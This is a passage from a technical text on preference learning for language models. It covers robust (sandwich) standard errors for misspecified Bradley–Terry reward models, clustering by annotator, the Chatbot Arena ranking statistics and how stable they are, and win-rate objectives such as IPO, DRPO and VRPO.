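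They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. They also tried accuracy measures that ignore errors unlikely to harm training, such as misrankings among responses that score below the policy's average. These measures usually predicted the trained model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

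## How uncertain the fitted result is

With unlimited comparisons, minimizing a preference loss would give the pseudo-true parameter $\theta^*$. With a finite dataset, the estimate $\hat\theta$ differs from $\theta^*$ by an amount that depends on which labels were collected. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this difference. Most software computes it with a formula that is valid only if the assumed model of choice is correct.

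### The sandwich formula

Write $\rho_i(\theta)$ for the loss on comparison $i$ and $g_i$ for its gradient at $\theta^*$. The estimate minimizes the average loss $\hat L_n$, so the gradient of $\hat L_n$ is zero at $\hat\theta$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $\theta^*$ gives

$$0=\nabla\hat L_n(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i+A\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*),\qquad A=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\rho_i(\theta^*)\big],$$

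and therefore

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx-A^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i .$$

The gradients average to zero in expectation because $\theta^*$ minimizes the expected loss. If the comparisons are independent, the variance of their mean is $B/n$, where $B=\mathbb{E}[g_i g_i^\top]$. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

$$\frac{A^{-1}BA^{-1}}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *sandwich variance* because $B$ sits between two copies of $A^{-1}$. The derivation does not assume that the model is correct. In practice, we replace $\theta^*$ with $\hat\theta$ and the expectations with averages over the data.

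The textbook formula is $A^{-1}/n$, which is the same thing when $A=B$. To see when that holds, let $f_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to label $y$, and let $\rho=-\log f_\theta$. The probabilities of all labels sum to one for every $\theta$. Differentiating that sum twice gives

$$\sum_y f_\theta(y)\,\nabla^2\rho=\sum_y f_\theta(y)\,\nabla\rho\,\nabla\rho^\top .$$

Average curvature equals average squared gradient if the labels occur with the model's own probabilities. $A$ and $B$ are these averages over the labels that people actually give, so $A=B$ if the model is right. Otherwise the two matrices generally differ, and White's information matrix test uses the difference to test the model.

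### What misspecification adds

Suppose that a response's score is linear in its features, and let $z$ be the difference between the two responses' features. Write $p$ for the preference probability and $\sigma$ for the fitted one, $\sigma(\theta^*\cdot z)$. The gradient of the logistic loss is $(\sigma-y)z$, where $y$ is 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. Averaging over labels gives

$$A=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(1-\sigma)\,zz^\top\big],\qquad B=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\{p(1-p)+(p-\sigma)^2\big\}\,zz^\top\Big].$$

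The term $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a label, and $(p-\sigma)^2$ is the model's squared error on that comparison. The factor in $B$ minus the factor in $A$ is $(p-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)$, which is positive where the model is overconfident or favours the wrong response, and negative where it is underconfident. The textbook standard error can therefore be too small or too large.

In an example with a one-parameter model, half the comparisons have a feature difference of 1, and annotators prefer the first response with probability 0.9. The other half have a difference of 2, and the probability is 0.6. No single $\theta$ fits both halves, and minimizing the logistic loss gives $\theta \approx 0.515$.

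| Feature difference | Preference probability | Fitted probability | Curvature | Mean squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.234 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.775 | 1.035 |
| Average | | | $A=0.505$ | $B=0.600$ |

With 1,000 labels, the textbook standard error is $\sqrt{1/(1000A)}=0.0445$ and the sandwich standard error is $\sqrt{B/(1000A^2)}=0.0485$. A nominal 95% interval from the textbook formula would contain the limit about 93% of the time.

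The calculation assumes that the number of comparisons of each kind is random. Buja and colleagues (2014) stress in *Models as Approximations* that this randomness is a separate source of variation when the model is wrong, because the fit then depends on which inputs appear in the sample. If the developer instead collects exactly 500 comparisons of each kind, the misfit terms cancel, only $p(1-p)$ remains in $B$, and the standard error is 0.0454.

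In the running example, free scores with equal comparison frequencies put $b$ ahead of $a$ by 0.37 and ahead of $c$ by 1.43. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the first lead is 0.096 by the textbook formula and 0.098 by the sandwich formula. For the second lead, the standard errors are 0.107 and 0.094. The textbook error is too large here because the fit predicts that $b$ beats $c$ 81% of the time, but the true rate is 95%, so the labels vary less than the fit implies.

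A small $\beta$ magnifies these errors in the policy. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy raises $b$ relative to $a$ by a factor of 42, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 290.

### When one annotator supplies many labels

Both formulas so far treat comparisons as independent. An annotator who dislikes long answers dislikes them every time, so the gradients from that person's comparisons tend to push the estimate in the same direction. This correlation affects the uncertainty of the estimate even if the pooled choices fit Bradley–Terry perfectly.

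The remedy is to add up the gradients within each annotator before squaring them:

$$B_{\text{cluster}}=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{i\in k} g_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in k} g_i\Big)^{\!\top}\right],$$

where $k$ runs over annotators. If everyone gives $m$ labels and any two gradients from the same person have correlation $r$, this multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)r$. Suppose that 50 people each supplied 20 of the 1,000 labels in the one-parameter example, with a correlation of 0.1. The factor is 2.9, and the standard error rises from 0.0485 to about 0.083. The textbook interval would now contain the limit only about 71% of the time, so ignoring the annotators does far more damage here than ignoring the misspecification.

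Asking the same 50 people for more labels soon stops helping. Even with unlimited labels from each of them, the standard error would stay at about 0.069. A thousand people giving one label each would bring it back to 0.0485.

Public datasets differ widely in how many labels each person contributes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 338,704 conversations from 143 people for HH-RLHF. If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, these carry about as much information as 1,400 independent labels. The paper's own voting site had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, or 2.7 each. The same correlation would widen its confidence intervals by only about 8% if everyone voted equally often.

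The clustered formula needs many annotators, because it estimates $B$ from one sum per person. In an exchange published by the makers of the statistics package Stata, Newson warns that such variances are more robust but become unreliable when there are few clusters. The usual normal approximation ignores the sampling error in the variance estimate itself.

### Freedman's objection

Freedman (2006), in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, doubted that robust standard errors are worth using. He argued that the usual standard errors are nearly right when the model is. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich estimator may correct the variance, but the parameters are likely to be meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". The formula also ignores bias, which may be large.

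In the running example with 1,000 labels, the sandwich interval for $b$'s lead over $a$ runs from 0.18 to 0.57. A developer who reads it as evidence that people prefer $b$ to $a$ would be wrong, since 55% prefer $a$. More labels would only narrow the interval around the same misleading lead.

The fitted result can still be useful as a descriptive statistic. Buja and colleagues treat regression slopes as summaries of whatever distribution produced the data, without assuming that the linear model is true. The slope then depends partly on how the inputs are distributed, and inference needs standard errors that remain valid when the model is wrong. Reid (2024), in lecture slides, summarizes the strategy as "change the inference goal, proceed more or less as usual".

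This works if someone chose the summary deliberately. A fit with equal comparison frequencies ranks responses by their average win rate, which is a reasonable goal, and the interval for $b$'s lead is then valid for a clearly defined quantity. But developers often train reward models on whatever pairs they could get. The limit then depends on frequencies that nobody chose, and Freedman's objection still applies.

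### How Chatbot Arena estimates its scores

Chatbot Arena is a public example of a chosen target. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one. The site fits one Bradley–Terry score to each language model, so the items being compared are whole systems instead of responses to a prompt. Chiang and colleagues define the scores as those that minimize the expected logistic loss when every pair of models is equally common. This definition makes sense whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds.

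The site doesn't show all pairs equally often, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's loss by the probability of showing that pair. If 80% of the comparisons in the running example are between $a$ and $b$, this weighting recovers the equal-frequency scores and puts $b$ back in first place. The weighted estimate is less precise, though, because part of it depends on a few heavily weighted votes. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of $b$'s lead over $c$ is 0.150, compared with 0.094 if all pairs had been equally common.

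Chiang and colleagues compared sandwich confidence intervals with bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the scores on many resampled datasets. They chose the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples. In their simulations, the intervals had roughly the nominal coverage. However, they generated the votes from Bradley–Terry scores, so they did not test the intervals under a wrong model, which is the case the sandwich is designed for.

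The site, now called Arena, still uses a similar method. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), its published intervals came from the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a closed-form calculation for M-estimators. The two methods gave nearly identical intervals. The same update weighted each vote inversely to how often its pair of models appears, which widened the intervals and produced more ties. In May 2026 Arena added terms to the fit to account for two biases in one source of votes. Those voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had already been chatting with.

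Arena reports each model's rank and a range for that rank. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own, and a similar count gives the worst rank.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site uses. Reweighting does correct for how often each pair is sampled, at least when there are many votes and every pair is represented. But when Bradley–Terry fails, the scores also depend on which models are on the list. In the running example, withdrawing $c$ moves the lead from $b$ to $a$.

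The intervals may also ignore that votes by the same person can be dependent. The example that LMArena published with its open-source ranking code loads only the two models' names and the winner, so a fit on those columns can't cluster by voter.

### When earlier votes determine the next pair

Choosing pairs adaptively reduces the number of votes needed. Chiang and colleagues favour the pairs for which another vote should shrink the confidence interval most. In a simulation, random sampling needed 54% more votes than this method to estimate win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate Bradley–Terry scores.

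Adaptive choice breaks the derivation of the sandwich in two places. The comparisons are no longer independent draws from one distribution, and when the model is wrong, each change in the sampling probabilities moves the parameter that the votes are estimating. Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas (2026), in *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification*, fix the second problem by naming one set of frequencies in advance and defining $\theta^*$ by those. Each observation then gets the weight

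$$\frac{\text{its chosen frequency}}{\text{its sampling probability when it was drawn}} .$$

If the model were right, an analyst could use almost any weights, and earlier methods used less extreme ones to keep the variance stable. When the model is wrong, only weighting by this ratio gives an estimate of the intended target.

The variance needs separate treatment because it can keep fluctuating if the sampling probabilities never settle, which is likely when the best options are nearly tied. Leiner and colleagues predict the variance at each step from the data so far and use the prediction to rescale that step. On partly simulated data from an osteoarthritis study, their method controlled its error rate, while existing adaptive methods failed once the model was wrong.

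Arena weights votes by how often each pair has appeared overall, which isn't the same as the probability of showing that pair at the time of the vote. The difference is probably small if these probabilities change slowly. Leiner and colleagues also assume that the population stays the same over time, but a public website's users and prompts change.

### Dropping a handful of votes

A ranking can have valid confidence intervals and still depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena.

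The search by Huang and colleagues uses the same quantities as the sandwich variance. Dropping comparison $i$ moves the estimate by about $A^{-1}g_i/n$, and the sandwich variance is the sum of the squares of these movements. The search ranks the votes by how much each one supports the leader's margin over a rival, removes the most influential, and refits the scores exactly. Because the refit is exact, every reversal it reports is real, though it may miss others. It takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

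More data reduces random error but does not necessarily make a result less sensitive to worst-case removal. Suppose a model beats its only rival in 50.5% of 100,000 votes. Its lead is more than three standard errors from a tie, yet deleting 1,000 of its winning votes, or 1% of the data, erases it. With ten times as many votes and the same win rate, the lead is ten standard errors, but deleting winning votes equal to 1% of the data still erases it.

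*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to seven datasets and to reversed votes.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Removals that change the leader | Reversed results that change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
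| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings are more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts. But the basketball result makes careless voting a less convincing explanation for fragile rankings, since votes don't decide basketball games. A ranking can be fragile simply because the top competitors are close.

The Chatbot Arena sample covers 64 models, with about 1,800 comparisons each on average. Erasing a lead of one standard error would take several dozen well-chosen votes, so a lead that five votes can erase was already well within the error bars. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must overtake the higher-ranked one with no overlap between their intervals. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but in some datasets it was still possible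 by changing at most 5% of the data. Random changes of the same size hardly affected the overall ranking.

Intervals also don't account for the selection of scores before publication. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing on Chatbot Arena and selective reporting of the scores. If a company tests ten equally good variants and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Arena still allows companies to test several variants, but marks scores from this testing as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the model's release.

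### Ranking without a Bradley–Terry fit

Another answer to Freedman is to define the target first and use the model only to estimate it. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines its target by applying a known formula to the preference probabilities for each prompt and averaging the result over prompts. The formula can give, for instance, each language model's average win rate or a Bradley–Terry score.

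Their version of the Bradley–Terry score is a least-squares fit to the log-odds. It agrees with the logistic fit if the model holds. In the running example, it gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 1.32 and 2.03 relative to $c$, while the logistic fit gives 1.06 and 1.43. When the model is wrong, two analysts who both report "Bradley–Terry scores" may therefore be estimating different quantities.

Any machine-learning method, including a language model acting as judge, can supply the estimated probabilities. Averaging them would carry the method's errors into the ranking, so Frauen and colleagues add a correction computed from the real labels, a form of doubly robust estimation. The intervals can then be valid even though the predictor is a black box. For this to work, every pair must have some chance of being labeled on every kind of prompt, and, given the prompt, the choice of pairs to label must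 not depend on the preferences.

The method gives error bars for a few averages over many prompts, but a developer training a language model needs to know how far to trust the score of a single response, which is much harder to determine.

### Where the theory stops for large networks

The sandwich formula requires inverting $A$, which has no inverse for a large network. Each comparison constrains roughly one direction in parameter space, so with 100,000 comparisons and eight billion parameters, the loss is flat along almost every direction. A pseudo-inverse solves this if moving along the flat directions changes nothing we want to measure, as when the move only adds a constant to all of a prompt's scores. But in a network, moving along a flat direction can change the scores of new responses even when every training score stays the same.

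The Taylor expansion also assumes that the loss has one minimizer, but a network's loss has many. Two training runs on identical labels can end at different minimizers if their random starting weights or data order differ. The formula measures only how the estimate varies with the labels, so it leaves out this variation.

The derivation assumes that the gradient is zero at the estimate, and early stopping breaks this assumption. Training for longer brings a different problem. If a network has memorized its labels and gives every recorded winner a lead of 10, the curvature and the squared gradients are both almost zero. In a one-parameter model with a feature difference of 1, the textbook variance would then be about 22,000 times the sandwich variance, and neither would describe the real uncertainty.

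Frauen and colleagues warn that valid intervals are generally hard to obtain when a neural network computes the scores. Developers have several partial substitutes for these intervals.

The simplest approach is to freeze the network and fit only a final linear layer, which typically has a few thousand weights. The sandwich formula, clustered by annotator, applies again if there are many more annotators than weights or if the developer needs only a few combinations of the weights. The resulting intervals don't account for uncertainty in the frozen features.

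Stanford's course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes a Bayesian alternative that combines the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a Gaussian-process prior on the reward function, which makes similar responses likely to have similar rewards. The exact posterior is intractable, so the text approximates it by a Gaussian centred on the most probable rewards, with variance equal to the inverse of the curvature there. Uncertainty is then larger for responses unlike any in the data. But this variance is the textbook formula with a prior added, so it still depends on the choice model being right. *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator* (Szpiro, Rice and Lumley, 2010) derives a Bayesian version of the sandwich, but for regression rather than reward networks.

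Developers can also train several reward models from different random starts and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This captures the variation between runs that the formula misses, but it can't reveal an error that all the models share. With enough equal-frequency data from the running example, every model would rank $b$ above $a$, even though the majority prefers $a$.

Estimating the uncertainty in held-out accuracy requires no theory of training, because the network is already fixed when it is tested. If a reward model agrees with 70% of 2,000 new labels, the standard error is about 1 percentage point when the labels are independent. It is about 1.7 points if each annotator supplied 20 labels and the correlation within annotators is 0.1. These standard errors apply to the average over comparisons like those in the test, so they don't give an error bar for a single response.

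The gap matters more as reward models replace some human voting. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced in July that the site also ranks language models with reward models trained on its users' votes. Scoring more prompts reduces the sampling error in such a ranking, but any error in the reward model remains.

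## Objectives that aim at the win rate

Freedman's objection loses much of its force if the developer picks a target that exists whatever people's preferences look like. One such target is a policy's *win rate*, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the policy's response to an opponent's response for the same prompt:

$$W(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim D}\big[p(y\succ y')\big].$$

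Here $D$ is the distribution of the opponent's responses, and the opponent is usually the reference policy. The definition uses only preference probabilities, so it makes sense even when no scores fit them. If a policy always gives the same response, its win rate equals that response's weighted win rate. In the running example, a policy that always gives $b$ has a win rate of 0.633 against a uniform reference policy. Any other policy's win rate is an average of its responses' weighted win rates.

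Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that comparison data alone support only one kind of evaluation, the average of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the preference probability and $h$ is some increasing function. The plain win rate is the case $h(p)=p$. They derive this from two conditions. With a single prompt, response and opposing response, the evaluation must rise with the preference probability. With a mixture of prompts, policies or opponents, it must equal the corresponding average of the evaluations of the individual cases. The result depends mostly on this averaging condition, which a developer who cares most about the worst-served users would reject.

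The simplest way to raise the win rate is to fine-tune the model on the winning responses. Zhang and Ranganath show that if both responses in each pair come from $D$ and the policy learns the winners' distribution exactly, its win rate is one half plus twice the variance of the weighted win rates. In the running example, the win rate is only 0.536, because $c$ wins some comparisons and the policy still produces it 21% of the time.

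### From the win rate to IPO

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, add the usual penalty and maximize $W(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Write $v(y)$ for the weighted win rate of $y$. The objective is then the RLHF objective with $v$ in place of the reward, so its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}.$$

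Let $u(y)=\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$. At the optimum, $u(y)-u(y')=\big(v(y)-v(y')\big)/\beta$ for every pair, which suggests training the policy to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. The developer doesn't know $v$, but a label can stand in for it. Let $I$ be 1 if $y$ wins and 0 otherwise, and consider

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim D}\left[\left(u(y)-u(y')-\frac{I}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

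For a single pair, the expected label is $p(y\succ y')$, which generally differs from $v(y)-v(y')$. But the two versions of the loss differ only by a constant. Expanding the squares leaves one term in each that involves both the policy and the preferences. With the label, that term contains

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u(y)-u(y'))\,I\big]=\mathbb{E}[u(y)v(y)]-\mathbb{E}\big[u(y')(1-v(y'))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[u(y)\,(2v(y)-1)\big].$$

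Replacing $I$ with $v(y)-v(y')$ gives the same result, since $v$ averages one half. Both steps assume the two responses are independent draws from $D$.

Each record can enter the loss twice, once with the winner listed first and $I=1$, and once with the loser first and $I=0$. Averaging the two squares and dropping a constant leaves IPO's squared loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(u(y_i^w)-u(y_i^l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

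For every record, the loss pulls the winner's lead in log-ratio towards the same number, $1/(2\beta)$, and conflicting labels average out. When only two responses exist, the loss is lowest when the response preferred with probability $p$ leads by $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With more responses, the fitted leads equal the differences in weighted win rate, divided by $\beta$.

In the running example at $\beta=0.1$, IPO raises the probability of $b$ by a factor of 2.3 relative to $a$ and 24 relative to $c$, and its policy has a win rate of 0.60. DPO raises the same relative probabilities by factors of 42 and over a million. Both methods put the responses in the same order, because the logistic fit with free scores also ranks by weighted win rate. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO's optimum never changes the relative probability of two responses by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the same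 $\beta$ has a quite different effect in the two losses.

The limit on the gaps matters most when one response wins every recorded comparison, which routinely happens when each pair has only one label. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, DPO then drives the loser's probability to zero at any $\beta$, while IPO at $\beta=1$ gives the winner a probability of 62%. Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less than DPO here because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

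Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed margin may be too small to overturn the reference policy's ranking. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 5, so a losing response that starts out more than about 150 times as likely as the winning one remains more likely even when training fits the recorded preferences exactly.

One example offered in support of IPO is flawed. Azar and colleagues give four responses, of which the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time and the first beats the second 99% of the time. They report that IPO picks the fourth and DPO the first. If all pairs are equally common, the minimizer of DPO's loss also ranks responses by win rate, which is 69% for the fourth and 50% for the first. The reported difference must therefore have another cause, such as an uneven sample of pairs or unfinished training.

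### What IPO still assumes

IPO needs no model of how people choose, but it requires *coverage*. Azar and colleagues' uniqueness theorem assumes that the comparison data and the reference policy can produce exactly the same responses. If annotators see only two of three responses, the loss determines the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, but the third can have any probability.

IPO also relies on the independent draws more heavily than DPO does. In the earlier example, four responses have scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare only the first with the last, the second with the third, and the third with the last. Without the label flips, the logistic fit recovers the true scores. IPO, however, puts the first response 0.99 ahead of the last and the second 1.52 ahead of the last, in units of $1/(2\beta)$. It ranks the second above the first because win rates, like label flips,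 shrink one large lead more than two moderate ones.

The derivation uses the reference policy in two ways. It measures the KL penalty against this policy, which the developer has. It also assumes that the compared responses were sampled from this policy, which is often false for public datasets that contain other models' text. With such data, IPO aims at the win rate against those other models, and reaches it only if each pair still consists of two independent draws.

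Finally, the policy class has to contain the optimum. It does not in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, and there unbalanced data lead IPO to a policy slightly worse than the reference. Directly maximizing $W(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ does not lower the win rate if the class includes the reference policy, for the same reason that two-stage RLHF does not lower the reward.

### Three estimates of a win rate

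Maximizing the win rate directly requires estimating $W(\pi)$ for policies that produced none of the compared responses. The *doubly robust* estimator is a standard tool for this kind of problem in research on missing data and causal inference. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applied it to texts with numerical ratings, and *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied it to comparisons.

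Suppose that both responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ in a record come from the reference policy, and let $Z$ be 1 if $Y_1$ wins and 0 otherwise. The *direct* estimate uses a fitted preference model $\hat g(y,y')$. It draws responses from the new policy, predicts how they would fare against the recorded ones, and averages

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_1)+\hat g(y,Y_2)\big]$$

over the records. It is only as good as $\hat g$.

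The *importance-weighted* estimate has no preference model. It gives each response the weight $w(y)=\pi(y)/\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is large for responses that the new policy produces more often than the reference policy, and averages

$$\tfrac12\big[w(Y_1)\,Z+w(Y_2)\,(1-Z)\big].$$

This is half the average weight of the recorded winners. It is right if the reference probabilities $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are right.

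The *combined* estimate starts from the direct one and adds a correction based on the model's errors on the real labels:

$$\tfrac12\big[w(Y_1)-w(Y_2)\big]\big[Z-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big].$$

One correct ingredient is enough. If $\hat g$ is right, $Z-\hat g$ averages zero for every pair, so the correction vanishes whatever the weights. If the weights are right, they turn the average error on recorded pairs into the average error on pairs of a new response and a reference response, which is exactly what the direct estimate gets wrong. In general, writing $w^*$ for the true weights, the remaining bias is

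$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(w(Y_1)-w^*(Y_1)\big)\big(p(Y_1\succ Y_2)-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big)\Big].$$

It is a product of two errors, and it disappears when either one does.

In the running example with a uniform reference policy and a new policy that always answers $b$, the correct weights are 3 for $b$ and 0 for the other answers. If the preference model predicts 0.5 for every pair, the correction averages 0.133, which brings the estimate from 0.5 to the true 0.633. If the developer also wrongly believes that the reference policy answers $b$ half the time, the weight on $b$ falls to 2 and the average correction falls to 0.089.

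| Estimate | Correct reference probabilities | $b$'s probability misstated as 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, model stuck at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Importance-weighted | 0.633 | 0.422 |
| Combined, model stuck at 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.589 |
| Combined, correct model | 0.633 | 0.633 |

The combined estimate is also less noisy. With 1,000 comparisons and correct weights, its standard error is 0.015 using the useless model and 0.013 using a perfect one, compared with 0.023 for the importance-weighted estimate.

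An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would have worked just as well here. At equal frequencies, the free-score logistic fit predicts that $b$ beats $a$ 59% of the time and $c$ 81% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but averaging them with 50% for $b$ against itself gives the correct win rate, 0.633, because the fit matches each response's total wins. The average is no longer correct when the response frequencies in the comparison data differ from those in the opponent's distribution. If 80% of the comparisons are between $a$ and $b$, the direct estimate from the logistic fit drops to 0.58. The estimate is also wrong when a penalty shrinks the scores, or when prompts share parameters, since a network can then match wins only for combinations of its features.

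### Training on the combined estimate

Xu and colleagues' doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) trains a policy to maximize the combined estimate minus a KL penalty. They bound how far its win rate falls short of the best in the policy class, without assuming Bradley–Terry. Model errors enter the bound only as a product, so errors of 10% in each ingredient contribute on the order of 1%. When Bradley–Terry does hold, their bound for two-stage RLHF contains the full error in the reward, and their bound for DPO contains the full error in the reference policy. These are upper bounds, so the actual shortfalls need not follow the same order.

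Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences. A DPO-trained policy had a true win rate of 0.681 over the model it started from. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its output with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reference policy by substituting the base model from before fine-tuning. With both spoiled, the mean squared error over 500 simulations was large and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. With either one intact, the error was much smaller, and with both intact it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. The pattern fits the theory, although a consistent bias would be a more realistic failure of the preference model than random output.

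The evidence on trained policies is harder to interpret. For summaries of Reddit posts, a GPT-4o judge preferred DRPO's output to IPO's 98.5% of the time. The two methods have the same target, so the wide margin must come from estimation or tuning rather than the objective. On the HH dialogue data, DRPO beat two-stage RLHF 57% of the time with the same Bradley–Terry reward model. On the general prompts of AlpacaEval 2, DRPO with a more flexible preference model beat the starting model 85% of the time, while Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, did so 91% of the time. Xu and colleagues think a preference model that allowed for label noise would improve DRPO's result.

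### Less variance around the same limit

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the usual reward model or DPO policy and accept that it may be misspecified. They use a similar correction with the more modest aim of estimating the pseudo-true parameter of that model or policy more precisely.

Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary preference model. Let $\ell_\theta$ be the ordinary loss on a labelled pair, and $\bar\ell_\theta$ the loss on a pair averaged over the labels that the auxiliary model predicts. VRPO minimizes

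$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell_\theta(\text{record }i)-\bar\ell_\theta(\text{pair }i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{new pairs}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell_\theta\big],$$

where the new pairs are fresh responses to the same prompts. If the recorded pairs also came from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the two auxiliary terms cancel in expectation, however poor the auxiliary model is. The limit therefore stays where it was.

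VRPO's gain comes from averaging over fresh pairs, which removes the part of the sandwich variance that misspecification adds when the mix of pairs is random. At best, this would lower the standard error in the one-parameter example from 0.0485 to 0.0454. A correct model has no such term, and Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO then brings no improvement in large samples. VRPO also cannot repair the misfit, so with the logistic loss in the running example it would still put $b$ ahead of $a$, with a slightly smaller error bar.

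On HH, across five sampling temperatures, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's about 77–81% of the time and to Dr. DPO's 53–64% of the time. VRPO used a hinge loss in these runs, but the hinge loss without the correction did worse than DPO, so the choice of loss doesn't explain the result.

Variance reduction may not explain it either. For the logistic loss, the bracket in the formula simplifies to $-(1-q)\,m$, where $m$ is the recorded winner's lead and $q$ is the probability that the auxiliary model gave to that win. The human labels therefore contribute only a term that rewards a larger lead linearly, with the most weight on wins to which the auxiliary model gave low probability. The rest of the objective trains the policy on fresh responses with labels from the more flexible auxiliary model, which could easily help on its own. Running DPO on the same fresh pairs with the auxiliary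 model's labels would separate the two effects.

### Which opponent to beat

A policy's win rate depends on the opponent, which is the obvious objection to using it. In the running example, always answering $b$ beats a uniform reference policy but loses to always answering $a$. If $c$ makes up less than an eighth of the opponent's responses, $a$ has a higher win rate than $b$.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, whatever fixed distribution the compared responses come from, some set of preferences has a response that beats every other by majority but that IPO doesn't rank first. For some transitive preferences, the choice of distribution can move the majority's favourite to any rank except last. The distribution can't change the order if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they do in every Bradley–Terry model.

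Even under Bradley–Terry, the gaps between responses' win rates depend on the opponent. If three responses have scores of 4, 3 and 0, the two good ones beat the poor one 98% and 95% of the time, so their win rates barely differ against a weak opponent. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO raises the best response's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 5 if the opponent produces all three equally often, and by a factor of 8 if the poor response makes up only a tenth of the opponent's output. DPO's limit would be the same in both cases.

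Defenders of the win rate can reply that when Bradley–Terry fails, DPO's ranking depends on the comparison data much as the win rate's ranking depends on the opponent, except that no one has explicitly chosen an opponent. Zhang and Ranganath also show that if Bradley–Terry holds and there is no KL penalty, the same policy maximizes the win rate against every opponent. When Bradley–Terry fails, the best policy can depend on the opponent, and Nash learning uses the toughest opponent allowed. Chen, He and colleagues prove that a distribution suited to the preferences can rank a majority winner first. The distribution they construct favours the better responses, but a developer has to know something about the preferences to choose it.

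Repeated training makes the choice of opponent harder to control. Many developers collect new comparisons from the latest policy and update the reference policy, which changes the opponent each round. Chen, He and colleagues prove that aggressive updates of this kind can make the policy oscillate forever when preferences cycle, and collapse onto a few responses when preferences are strongly transitive. They find similar behaviour for DPO, and give parameter ranges for which the process stabilises.

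### Strength of preference

A win counts the same whether the annotator barely noticed a difference or found the other response offensive. Changing $h$ doesn't fix this. RLHF under Bradley–Terry in effect takes $h$ to be the log-odds, which puts more weight on near-unanimous choices. Raising a preference probability from 98% to 98.7% then counts as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. But agreement between people shows little about how much any of them cares. The better defence of the win rate is that every method that uses only anonymous comparisons has the same limitation.

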